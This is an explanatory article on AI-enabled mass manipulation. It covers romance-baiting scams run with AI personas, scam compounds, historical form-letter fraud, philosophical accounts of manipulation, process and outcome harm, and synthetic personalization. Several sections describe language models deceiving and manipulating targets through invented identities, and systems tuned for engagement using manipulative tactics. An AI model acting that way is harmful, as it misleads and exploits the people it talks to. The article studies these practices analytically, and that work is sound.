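# Psychological manipulation at scale with AI: simulated personal contact, persuasion pipelines and harm to the people targeted

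## Mass outreach before and after language models

Psychological manipulation at scale means sending many people messages that feel personal to each of them and work by getting around their judgment. Romance fraud is the best-known case. Fake dating services, apps that use emotional tricks to keep people chatting, and covert political campaigns can work similarly. They all simulate personal contact by passing off mass messages or automated conversations as one person's individual attention to another.

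Simulating personal contact is a much older practice than computing, but AI has made it possible to keep up the pretence in thousands of conversations at once. Over two weeks in April 2026, for example, more than 4,700 AI personas on a network of fake dating apps talked with at least 25,000 people, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, whose model wrote the messages.

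### Who takes part

The operator is the person or organisation that runs a campaign and decides what its messages are for. Many operators are criminals, but businesses, political consultants and government bodies run campaigns too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an effort linked to Chinese law enforcement that appears to have used hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts to silence critics at home and abroad.

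A romance scam in the same OpenAI report shows the other parties involved in a campaign. The scam very likely ran from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. The operator got its text from a model provider, a company that runs a language model and gives others access to it (here, OpenAI itself). It reached people through distribution platforms, buying social media ads aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led first to a chatbot and then to the messaging app Telegram. Payment services, here banks and digital wallets, carried the money. The targets are the people a campaign contacts, whether or not it succeeds with them, and a target who suffers harm is a victim.

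None of the intermediary companies has to be complicit, and each handles only part of the scheme. For instance, a social network that shows the ad cannot see what happens after the target moves to Telegram.

Most campaigns also need workers, some of whom are victims themselves. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal syndicates house their staff and run fraud as an office business. Of the 145, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had survived trafficking.

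### Models, system prompts, personas and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Developers first train it on very large amounts of writing. Gressel and colleagues explain that the model is then fluent but not very useful in conversation, so developers train it further to follow instructions, keep a consistent character and avoid unsafe replies.

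According to Gressel and colleagues, models have no genuine emotions. But they learn the patterns of wording that go with empathy and rapport from the fiction, dialogue and supportive exchanges in their training text. A model can also use details from earlier in a conversation, as long as they still fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. This can make the person on the other end feel remembered.

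Anyone who builds a product on a model can give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the person chatting does not see. An airline might use one to keep a chatbot on the subject of bookings. A system prompt can also give the model a persona, an invented identity with a name, a history and a manner.

Personas do not depend on AI. One trafficking survivor told the same researchers about playing a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The bosses chose this job because most men would not ask much about it and it made the woman look financially independent. A human worker has to learn the part and stay in it for weeks, whereas an operator with a model writes it down once and can use it in any number of conversations.

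An AI agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop. At each step, it chooses an action based on what has happened so far, such as sending a message or looking up a record, and then uses the result to choose the next one. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only responds when someone writes to it, an agent can send the first message or follow up with a target who has stopped replying.

### The copied letter

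The "Spanish prisoner" letter is among the oldest forms of mass fraud on record. The writer claims to be a prisoner, usually in Spain and for political reasons, with a hidden fortune and a helpless daughter, and offers the recipient a share of the money in return for a modest advance. The historian Robert Whitaker traced these letters through British police and Foreign Office files in *Proto-Spam* (The Appendix, 2013). They date back at least to the Peninsular War of the early nineteenth century, and new waves reached Britain about every twenty years afterwards.

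In 1905 a London shopkeeper, Paul Webb, received a letter from a prisoner called "Luis Ramos". Webb telegraphed the prison chaplain whom Ramos had named as a go-between. A second letter arrived, addressed to a Mr. Thomas McGill. Four days later the same letter came again with Webb's name on it. Ramos was evidently filling in a template for each target.

Some of the blanks hardly needed filling because the wording fit any recipient. Zeus News' *The 9 Lives of the Spanish Prisoner* quotes an 1898 New York Times story summarizing the standard version, in which the prisoner has heard of the recipient's good character from a mutual friend, whom he cannot name "for reasons of caution".

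A template saved the swindler from inventing a new story each time, but somebody still had to find names, write each letter by hand and deal with the replies. For Webb, the swindler also produced letters from the chaplain in a different hand, a will, a death certificate and a Spanish newspaper notice of Ramos's death. The swindler asked for money, £59, only in the last letter, and Webb took the whole bundle to the police. Others paid, including Margaret McAllister in Scotland, who sent a cheque for £60. She got a letter acknowledging it, but no reply when she wrote again to ask for more information. The letters were also poorly researched, and one was addressed to a man who had been dead for over twenty years.

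By the 1930s a successor, "Vincente Olivier" of Mexico City, had a typewriter and a copy of *Who's Who*. With these, Olivier could send more letters and address fewer of them to people who had died. According to The Appendix, Olivier's work was hurried and only occasionally came with the elaborate stories and forged papers of the Ramos letters. Later technologies raised the volume enormously, but for a long time reaching more targets still meant giving each one less attention.

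### The computer-filled form letter

Copying was the first part of mass outreach to become nearly free. Mimeograph machines, on sale from the 1880s, could make dozens or hundreds of copies of a typed page, and the Multigraph of 1905 could produce thousands of typewritten letters an hour. According to the US Postal Service's history *Advertising Mail* (2023), third-class mail (the class that carried most advertising) grew from an estimated 301 million pieces in 1880 to more than 6 billion in 1930, while the population grew 2.4-fold.

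Finding targets also became cheap. By the mid-twentieth century, brokers rented out lists of names sorted by what people had bought or which causes they had given to. The Saturday Evening Post's *The “Junk Mail” Men* (2019) puts the price at about $20 per 1,000 names. A sender could mail around 3,000 people on a list and, if enough of them responded, go on to 100,000 or 500,000. Senders also tested different versions of a message against each other, which Ramos had no practical way to do.

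In the 1960s, computers began typing letters at high speed and inserting each recipient's details, so that every copy looked like a personal letter. Political fundraisers saw early on that this was useful. *Empire of Direct Mail* (Moriyama, 2022) follows the American consultant Richard Viguerie, whose firm built a database of likely conservative supporters and mailed them millions of unsolicited letters. According to Moriyama, the letters were meant to provoke fear and fury.

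The same technique had gentler uses. *Seeking Compliance* (Bourne, Fowler and Fowler, 1993) describes using computers to fit medical advice letters to individual patients by adding, removing or rearranging text. Evaluations suggested that people followed this advice more often than advice in an ordinary form letter, although the paper presents this as a preliminary finding.

A letter of this kind could use only what the sender knew before posting it. If the recipient wrote back with a doubt or a question, a person had to read the reply and think of an answer.

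### The scripted call centre and chat room

Telephone fraud relied on human callers working from scripts. Shover and Coffey (2002), in *The Origins, Pursuits and Careers of Telemarketing Predators*, interviewed 47 people convicted of telemarketing fraud in US courts. The firms bought "lead lists" of people with spare income or a record of answering promotions. The sales agents' scripts set out approaches that had succeeded before and a response to whatever the person on the phone might say. Agents weeded out the cautious and passed promising contacts to a more experienced, better-paid "closer". The best closers became "reloaders", who got people who had already paid to pay again.

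Scripts let a newcomer use the lines of the best salesperson in the building, but every call still needed a caller. Time magazine described a typical "boiler room" as a dozen or more employees who read from scripts and reached hundreds of potential victims a day, far fewer than a bulk mailing could reach. The labour was also expensive. Most of the people Shover and Coffey interviewed, a group that included owners and managers, said they made between $100,000 and $250,000 a year.

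*Telemarketing Predators* (National Institute of Justice, 2005), a summary of the same research, reported that the larger operations were breaking up under police attention and moving offshore. The scam compounds of Southeast Asia are offshore too, and far larger, and their workers contact victims through typed messages. Their main scam is romance-baiting, also known as pig butchering, in which the scammer builds an emotional relationship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment.

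Gressel and colleagues mapped a division of about 300 people in a scam compound in Myanmar and found that 87% of them worked on first contact and trust-building. Managers took over to extract the money at the end, a division of labour similar to that in boiler rooms. A former worker from another compound recalled having scripted dialogues to copy and paste, along with long training in how to give the target "emotional value". In the first few conversations, workers had to find out the target's job, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team then decided whether to continue.

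Text's big advantage over the telephone is that one worker can manage dozens of chats at a time. But trust takes weeks to build and somebody has to read every chat, so a syndicate that wants more relationships has to find, house and guard more workers.

### The model that answers

A language model can take over reading and replying to messages. In the Indonesian scam, a chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist and asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he was looking for. On Telegram, the scam combined automated messages with human workers. Staff used ChatGPT to translate and to write messages that pressed targets to pay for one "task" after another. The scammers' records suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI could not verify this.

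These operations still need people. The fake dating network paid gig workers to make live video calls and follow users back on social media, because its AI personas could do neither. Somebody also has to buy the ads, open the accounts and move the money. OpenAI doubts that AI-written text is what makes a campaign succeed. In the Indonesian case, it thinks targeted advertising was a large part of what drew people in.

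Language models let an operator automate much more of the conversation with a target. The sender of a form letter could vary the opening and perhaps a few later lines, but had to settle all of it before the target had said anything. A call-centre script could also cover the replies its author foresaw, and the worker handled the rest. A language model writes each message after taking in the last reply, so it can vary and sustain the whole conversation, including the parts nobody planned for. The operator sets the purpose and the persona once. After that, the number of conversations depends mostly on how many targets the operator can reach and how much computing it will pay for, and much less on how many staff it has to write messages. Olivier had to choose between reaching many targets and giving each one close attention, but an operator with a model can do a good deal of both.

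One of the three questions this raises is when such outreach counts as manipulation. Personal detail cannot be the test, since Bourne and colleagues used it to help patients follow medical advice and Ramos used it to ask for £59. A fundraising letter written to frighten people falls somewhere between these two cases.

The amount of text a campaign puts out is a poor guide to its effect. In one influence operation that OpenAI examined, some AI-generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none.

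The last question is how to assess harm that falls unevenly on many people. Margaret McAllister lost £60, which a police superintendent could record. A campaign that talks to 25,000 people may ruin a few of them and take small sums from many more, while the rest spend some evenings confiding in a person who does not exist. It is not obvious how to add up these harms, or whether adding them is the right approach.

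## How manipulation differs from persuasion, deception and pressure

A scammer who pretends to be a woman in love and a doctor who recommends an operation both want to change what somebody does. Philosophers call both of these influence, and they classify influence mainly by how it works.

Manipulation works by getting around or impairing the target's reasoning, though writers on the subject disagree about exactly what makes influence manipulative. It falls somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence and leaves the target free to weigh them. It can involve emotion, since fear is a reasonable response to a real danger. Coercion makes the consequences of refusing so bad that almost any reasonable person would give in, as when a blackmailer threatens to publish someone's private photographs. Deception means deliberately causing a false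 belief. Nudging means arranging a choice so that people tend to pick one option while the others stay open, as when a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level.

These categories overlap. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation can also occur without deception, because it is possible to play on someone's guilt or loneliness without giving them a false belief. A single conversation can mix several kinds of influence. The paper's example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and also shames the client about their body.

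Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival rate, although the two figures are equivalent. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door on the way to the interview.

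### Five accounts of manipulation

Guilt trips, confidence tricks and nagging all seem manipulative, but it is hard to see what they share. Philosophers usually propose a defining condition and then look for a clear case of manipulation that it excludes or an innocent case that it includes.

Manipulation is hard to define as influence that bypasses the target's reasoning, because most manipulators probably can't do that. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has often thought about it at length. The definition best fits subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink, but real subliminal advertising probably has no such power. Broadening the definition to cover every non-rational influence includes too much. People dress well for a first date to make an impression, and few would call this manipulation, although one evening's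 clothes are poor evidence of what someone is usually like. One could count suitable emotions and impressions as part of reason, but then one has to specify which are suitable, and that is close to what the definition was meant to explain.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a more promising version, in which manipulators make use of the target's reasoning. They interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that people do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry objects that "reasons" can mean several things, such as what would in fact benefit a person or what that person believes would.

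Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects this view but explains its appeal. Persuaders have to show their targets a reason and coercers have to show them a threat, so hiddenness would distinguish manipulation from both. The surgeon's choice of figures fits this view, since it probably works best on a patient who does not notice it.

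Guilt trips are the main difficulty in separating manipulation from persuasion, deception and pressure. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike has hidden nothing, yet he seems to have manipulated her. Werner (2024) notes in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum class such open influence as coercion or as persuasion, perhaps with bad reasons. Neither label fits Mike very well, because he threatens nothing and relies on Janice's guilt more than on any argument.

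Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to stay hidden, an attempt stops being manipulation when the target sees through it. If two people received the same mass text and only one saw through it, the sender would have manipulated only the other. Klenk thinks this requirement makes too much depend on the target and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be dealing with the manipulators.

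In *Manipulative Actions*, Robert Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as trickery and compares the manipulator to someone operating levers inside another person. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should follow what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. The manipulator's own ideals determine whether an act is manipulative, just as a speaker's own beliefs determine whether a statement is a lie.

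Noggle's best example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful, largely through hints and a misplaced handkerchief, and then exploits his jealousy. In Noggle's more everyday example of trickery, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry about it when only sadness is warranted.

Pressure is a problem for Noggle's account. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a man who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has cooked. If he means it, her belief is true and her alarm is appropriate, so the account wouldn't count his threat as manipulation. Relying on the manipulator's own ideals is also risky. Werner imagines a man called Egon who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when they are serving his interests. Egon lies to people and plays on their emotions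 but, on Noggle's account, never manipulates anyone. By the same reasoning, an operator with a low enough opinion of the targets would not be manipulating them.

Other writers treat manipulation as pressure that makes refusing unpleasant, though less so than coercion would. The ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is intimidated and takes the drug without being convinced. Nagging and peer pressure also fit this account. Iago's manipulation of Othello does not, because Iago can deceive him without pressuring him. Most writers therefore treat pressure as only one way of manipulating people.

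Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but does not explain what the two have in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Noggle has since proposed that both lead people into mistakes, and that pressure does so by getting them to act against their own better judgement. This may not fit every case, since giving in to someone who will not stop nagging can be sensible.

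On Klenk's own account, manipulators want to influence the target but do not choose their method for its power to show the target good reasons. Klenk first called this careless influence, but changed the word to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because swindlers are often careful planners. The best example is a politician, invented by the philosopher Moti Gorin, who wins an election with good arguments for protecting the environment. She doesn't care whether the arguments are sound and uses them only because they work on these voters. The voters reason well and reach true conclusions, so she has neither bypassed their reasoning nor tricked them into a false belief about the environment, but Gorin and Klenk both judge that she still manipulates them.

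Small children are a difficult case for Klenk's account. Parents often get a toddler to do something by whatever means will work, because the child cannot yet follow the reasons. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation but adds that it is often permissible. On this view, calling something manipulation is no longer a criticism, although most people use the word as one. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, acknowledge that the account may stray too far from ordinary speech.

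### Four test messages

Four invented messages show how much depends on the choice of account.

- A charity letter states true facts about the charity's work and addresses the donor by name.
- A mass text, apparently from a friend, urges people to get a vaccination that would do them good. The friend does not exist.
- Someone who is truly sorry asks a language model to draft an apology, then signs it and sends it.
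- A persona chats with someone for weeks and then sells them something. Suppose that the product is genuine and the price fair, so that the case does not turn on worthless goods.

| Message | Bypassing reason (strict) | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity letter | No | No | No | No | Depends why the charity chose the wording |
| Vaccination text | No | Yes, for those who believe in the friend | Yes | Only if it makes refusing unpleasant | Yes |
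| AI-drafted apology | No | Arguable | Only if the sender wants credit for the wording | No | Depends why the sender chose the wording |
| Persona that sells | No | Yes, until the buyer sees through it | Yes | Only if refusing feels like failing a friend | Yes |

Under the strict version of the bypassing account, none of the four counts as manipulation, because all the recipients read the message and think about it. This wrongly excludes the persona, where the buyer may deliberate for weeks, but about somebody who does not exist. Under the loose version, all four count to some degree, because a name, a friendship and a well-turned phrase can all move people without giving them a reason.

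The use of the donor's name does little to show whether the charity letter is manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalization as such, and argue that fitting reasons to a person can be part of rational persuasion. For example, someone with a history of burnout has particular reasons to take a break from work. Jongepier and Klenk agree that personalization isn't wrong in itself, but they consider it an aggravating factor because manipulators who know their targets well can tailor what they say to them.

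The letter's omissions may matter more than the name. In one of Noggle's cases, a charity collects for a good cause without mentioning that a very high share of the donations goes to overheads, including large salaries. Noggle would call such a letter manipulative even if every statement in it were true.

On Klenk's account, whether the charity's letter is manipulative depends on why the charity wrote it as it did. Klenk says that a marketer who puts up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits does not manipulate its readers, even without caring about the aims of every one of them. Likewise, a charity that wants money does not manipulate donors if it picks its facts because they are good reasons to give. But if it tests several versions, as the direct mailers did, and sends whichever raises the most money, true or not, it is indifferent in Klenk's sense, even if that version happens to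 be accurate. Two charities could therefore send identical letters with only one of them manipulating its donors, and donors could not tell which by reading the letter.

The vaccination text describes the vaccine accurately but misleads recipients about the sender. On Noggle's account, that false belief is enough to make the text manipulative, whatever good comes of it. Renzo's version of the reasoning account also fits the case well, because recipients do the right thing partly for a bad reason, which is that they wrongly believe a friend advised it.

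The apology divides opinion because the regret is real and only the source of the words is hidden. It could be called hidden influence, since the recipient cannot easily find out that a model chose the phrases. But the recipient does know the main thing, that the sender is sorry and would like forgiveness. For Noggle, it matters whether the sender wants the recipient to think the wording took hours of thought. For Klenk, it matters whether the sender kept the draft because it explained what went wrong or because it seemed likely to work. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, part of the same blog series as *Rethinking Manipulation*, warns that people who use generative AI may manipulate others unwittingly and without bad intentions.

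Some philosophers conclude from disagreements like these that no single condition defines manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argues that the word is associated with several features, including deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, none of which is necessary or sufficient. When someone complains of manipulation, Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. This works well for mass outreach, because one can object that the friend was invented, or that the persona concealed a sale for weeks, without first defining manipulation.

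### The argument that a model cannot manipulate

When a language model writes the messages, there is a further difficulty about who, if anyone, is doing the manipulating. One argument concludes that nobody is:

1. Nobody can manipulate without having intentions.
2. A language model has no intentions, since it only predicts words.
3. Therefore a model cannot manipulate anyone.
4. In a fully automated conversation, the model writes everything the target reads.
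5. Therefore nobody manipulates the target of a fully automated conversation.

An example from the philosopher Marcia Baron supports the premise that manipulation must be intentional. She observes that it would be strange to apologise for manipulating someone and then add that you had not meant to and had not realised you were doing it. On Noggle's account, the manipulator must also intend to lead the target astray.

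Kate Manne offers a counterexample in Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan does not consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but that is what the gifts are for, and Manne thinks she manipulates them. Small children can also seem manipulative before they can form complicated plans.

One reply is that models have no intentions, but the operator does. Line 5 does not follow, because a person can manipulate someone without writing the words. Workers in scam compounds copied and pasted scripted dialogues, and their bosses were manipulating the targets whatever the workers intended. An operator who gives a model a false identity and a sales target is in the same position as those bosses, with the model as a tool.

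This reply is weaker when nobody intended the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps whatever holds users' attention. It might well end up using techniques that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. One could still blame the designers for carelessness, or say that the algorithm exerts a "manipulation-like" influence without literally manipulating anyone.

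Klenk rejects the opening premise and replaces intention with function. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping customers, whatever any individual designer intended. The test is whether the aim of showing people good reasons explains why the system influences them as it does. A video recommender that exists to keep people watching fails this test, so it counts as manipulative. Klenk admits that this approach risks classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative. A chatbot trained only to produce replies that users rate highly could fail the test even while giving sound advice.

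Manipulation can also be defined by what a model produces. Under the definition El-Sayed and colleagues use, an output is manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. It must work by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. And it must do this in a way likely to damage the independence or quality of the person's decision-making.

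None of these conditions depends on the model's intent, so a researcher can apply them to a transcript. Judging what is "likely to damage" someone's decisions is hard, because a graphic description of lung cancer might panic one smoker and give another a clearer idea of the risk.

For most campaigns in this field, the argument from intention makes little practical difference, because an operator supplies the intention. It matters more for products whose makers set only engagement or sales as the goal and left the method to the system. Calling those products manipulative requires Klenk's account, a definition based on outputs, or a standard of care for designers.

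### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy or reasoning. Outcome harm is the harm, such as lost money or an injury, that results from what the person then believes or does.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. An AI system might use sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. El-Sayed and colleagues consider this outcome harm without process harm. The vaccination text involves process harm without outcome harm, at least for recipients who benefit from the vaccine.

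The distinction between process harm and outcome harm is useful partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight, and the sender often cannot know which of them is reading. But a manipulative method may be visible in the message before anyone acts on it. El-Sayed and colleagues also expect process harm to make bad outcomes more likely, because people whose reasoning has suffered are less able to choose what is good for them.

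Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used separate proxies for process harm and outcome harm in experiments at Google DeepMind, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The proxy for process harm is propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. The proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result.

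Counts of tactics and changes of mind are both rough substitutes for a measure of manipulation. A count of tactics does not show whether anyone's reasoning suffered. People may change their minds because of the honest arguments in a conversation, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy. A change of mind may also do no harm. The EU's AI Act, in contrast, focuses mainly on outcomes, and bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

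It is less clear who suffers process harm when an attempt at manipulation fails. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, because the manipulator disregards the target's capacity to deliberate and tries to subvert it. That is a reasonable criticism of the sender, but it is strange to say that someone who deleted the message after two words and forgot about it was harmed. On the hidden-influence account, the sender did not manipulate that person. The number of people who suffered process harm from the fake dating network could therefore range from only those who believed in the personas to everyone who talked to one.

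A few philosophers doubt that manipulation harms autonomy. Sarah Buss argues that its victims still make their own choices. One possible reply is that people with false beliefs about how to reach their goals are less able to reach them, which is a kind of loss of autonomy. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. If Gibert is right, process harm is a convenient label for several different wrongs.

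### Manipulation for the target's own good

One view among philosophers is that manipulation is wrong "pro tanto", meaning that it always counts against an action, though other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, a manipulative vaccination text is open to objection even if it leaves every recipient better off. This is more common than the view that manipulation is wrong only because of its harmful outcomes, which few philosophers accept.

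The Stanford Encyclopedia entry tests this view on the case of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. It seems plausible that Irving did the right thing overall, but that an honest way of doing it would have been better. Some would say that Irving protected Tonya's autonomy, since the decision to leave was her own. Renzo disagrees, arguing that although Irving wants Tonya to reach her own goal, he does not treat her as someone free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

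Others think manipulation needs no special excuse. For Shlomo Cohen, calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation easier is manipulation, and he argues that manipulation is not typically bad. Buss makes a similar point about courtship. This dispute is partly about how widely to use the word, since people who apply it to everyday tact will find most manipulation harmless.

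Irving has a stronger excuse than the sender of the vaccination text. Irving knows Tonya and is helping her keep to a decision she has already made. The sender of a mass text knows almost nothing about the recipients and could have sent the same facts in the name of a real clinic. Some recipients may also have a medical reason to avoid the vaccine, and they may be less likely to think of mentioning it to a doctor if they are going along with a friend than if they are weighing the facts for themselves.

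## Templates that simulate personal contact

The sender of the vaccination text used a template to write to strangers as a friend. A template is a fixed message or instruction with blanks that the sender fills in differently for each target.

### The frame, the blanks and the implied claims

The fixed part of a template, or frame, contains the story and the request. The blanks hold details such as a name, a street or a recent purchase, which usually come from a list.

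Suppose an estate agent prints a note in a typeface that looks like handwriting and puts it through all sixty doors in a street. In the note, a young couple say they walked past the house on Sunday and would love to buy it. Only the house number differs between copies. Each household will probably conclude that a couple wrote the note, that they wrote it because they had just seen the house, and that nobody else received one. All three conclusions are false. The note implies the third without stating it, because a couple looking for a home wouldn't usually write to every house in a street.

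Targets find it hardest to check how many other people received the same message, because strangers in different cities have no reason to compare messages as neighbours might.

Personal details that seem confidential can make a false story easier to trust, even if they aren't actually confidential. *In-context learning for the classification of manipulation techniques in phishing emails* (2025), a study of emails that trick people into giving away passwords or money, lists the use of such details among the techniques it covers.

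### Synthetic personalization

The linguist Norman Fairclough called this manner of writing "synthetic personalization". He defined it in 1989 as giving an impression of "treating each of the people 'handled' en masse as an individual" (quoted in Spencer-Bennett, 2021, *The people’s critical linguistics*). He called the tendency compensatory, meaning that an institution uses a friendly tone to make up for dealing with people in bulk.

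Fairclough (1993), in *Critical discourse analysis and the marketization of public discourse*, found an example of simulated personal contact in job advertisements for British lecturers. An older university wrote that "applications are invited", while Sheffield City Polytechnic addressed the reader as "you" and called itself "we", as advertisers do. Fairclough worried about the effect on trust, because when so much public language is promotional, people cannot easily tell whether friendly talk is sincere or put on for effect.

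Synthetic personalization is broader than simulated personal contact, in which the sender wants the target to believe that someone wrote the message just for them. The polytechnic's advertisement used synthetic personalization, but nobody who read it thought that the staff had written it for one person.

Spencer-Bennett read what volunteers had written about manners in 1989 for the Mass Observation Project, an archive of everyday life in Britain. Of the 66 people in the sample, 38 mentioned how people address one another, and most of them disliked the growing informality. One woman complained that people who kept using her name in conversation reminded her of door-to-door salesmen "trying to create a warmth & familiarity which doesn't exist". The volunteers were older than the general population and their instructions listed first names as a possible topic, so the sample can't show how common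 the complaint was, but it suggests that some people recognized this false warmth long before computers could hold a conversation.

### From fixed wording to a fixed instruction

The wording of a traditional template hardly changes, so two people who compare their letters will see that both came from the same template. With a language model, the sender can use the same instruction for every letter and let the wording vary.

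David Kloiber, a candidate in the 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Kentucky, used AI to write tens of thousands of personalized letters to voters. Government Technology's *Congressional Candidate Uses AI to Write to Thousands* describes the process. Kloiber and a friend, Tom Szczygielski, collected details about each voter from voter files and web searches. They replaced the names with numbers and passed the data to an AI agent, which wrote each letter in Kloiber's style and tied it to one of a handful of bills he planned to file. Their own software then put the names back.

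Diane Arnson Svarlien, who translates ancient Greek tragedy and runs a programme that gives books to families, received a letter praising both activities. The model wrote the letter's sentence about Euripides. A form letter could have inserted her occupation, but somebody would have had to write that sentence in advance. The fixed parts were the candidate's voice, the list of bills, a code of conduct for the app and the aim of winning a vote.

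Kloiber said computing cost about $500, at most a few cents a letter, and the whole mailing cost a little under $50,000. Neither he nor Szczygielski checked every letter. One thanked a man for his wife's service as a nurse, but she had never been a nurse. Many letters were less personal than Svarlien's. Kloiber looked up some of the people who complained and found that most of their letters mentioned little more than their street and their voting record.

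Comparing two of these letters would not reveal a template the way comparing two form letters would, because what they share is the instruction, which the recipients never see.

### How a message can deceive without a false sentence

Svarlien's letter described her work accurately. Suppose that every other sentence in it was true as well. There is still an argument that a letter like this can deceive:

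1. To deceive people is to cause them to have a false belief deliberately, by any means.
2. Readers take a personal detail as evidence that somebody has given them individual attention.
3. The sender knows this and includes the detail partly for that reason.
4. Nobody has given these readers individual attention.
5. So the sender deceives those who draw the conclusion, even if every sentence is true.

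People can probably deceive others without using words. For example, people who leave a lamp on when they go on holiday hope burglars will think someone is home.

A letter that mentioned the recipient's work used to be good evidence that somebody had taken an interest, because a person had to look up each detail and write it down. Readers may still make this inference, even if most would not spell out the reasoning.

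It is easier to dispute whether the sender knows that a template will mislead people. A charity may insert names because its software does so by default, or because it seems polite. Donors who then think someone wrote to them personally are mistaken, but the charity has not deceived them. An estate agent who pays for a typeface that looks like handwriting can't claim not to have known.

Kloiber may never have read the letter that praised a particular voter's work. He would probably reject the premise about attention, since he told the newspaper that he was writing the letters himself "with the help of these tools", and the app did draw on many of his own writings and speeches. But this shows only that he gave thought to voters in general.

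Three kinds of ordinary mail test the argument:

- **Greeting cards.** Thousands of people send the same printed verse, and nobody is deceived, because everyone knows that cards come from a shop. The sender's attention lies in choosing, signing and posting the card, and it is real. An insurance company that sends out birthday cards with a signature printed to look like ink is closer to the estate agent.
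- **"Dear customer".** This greeting offers no sign of individual attention, so it gives the reader no reason to believe in any.
- **Openly automated mail.** A library reminder may include the borrower's name, the title of the book and the date it is due. It is full of personal detail, but the borrower knows that a computer sent it.

The library reminder shows that the premise about readers is too broad. A personal detail misleads only when the rest of the message suggests that a person chose it. This narrower premise still covers the estate agent's note and the insurer's card. It also explains why disclosing automation can prevent deception, provided that people see and understand the notice. Kloiber considered adding a notice but decided against it. He said he was not trying to deceive anyone and was glad that people easily recognized the use of AI, as Svarlien did at once.

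A name on an envelope no longer deceives many people, because they know computers can fill it in. But some readers learn this later than others, and those who have learned it also stop trusting the same detail when it comes from an honest sender.

### What a personal detail is worth as evidence

A calculation with invented figures shows how much honest senders can lose. Suppose 1 in 100 unexpected messages is genuine, meaning that a person wrote it for that recipient, and the rest are mass messages. A personal detail appears in 80% of genuine messages but only 1% of mass messages, because looking up details takes work.

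Out of 10,000 unexpected messages, 100 are genuine and 80 of these contain a detail. The other 9,900 are mass messages, and 99 of these contain one. A reader who sees a detail is therefore looking at one of 179 messages, 80 of which are genuine. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(genuine, given a detail) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.45

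The detail raises the chance that the message is genuine from 1% to about 45%. Automation then makes such details easy to add, so more mass messages include them.

| Share of mass messages with a detail | Genuine messages with a detail | Mass messages with a detail | Chance that a message with a detail is genuine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 80 | 99 | about 45% |
| 10% | 80 | 990 | about 7% |
| 80% | 80 | 7,920 | 1% |

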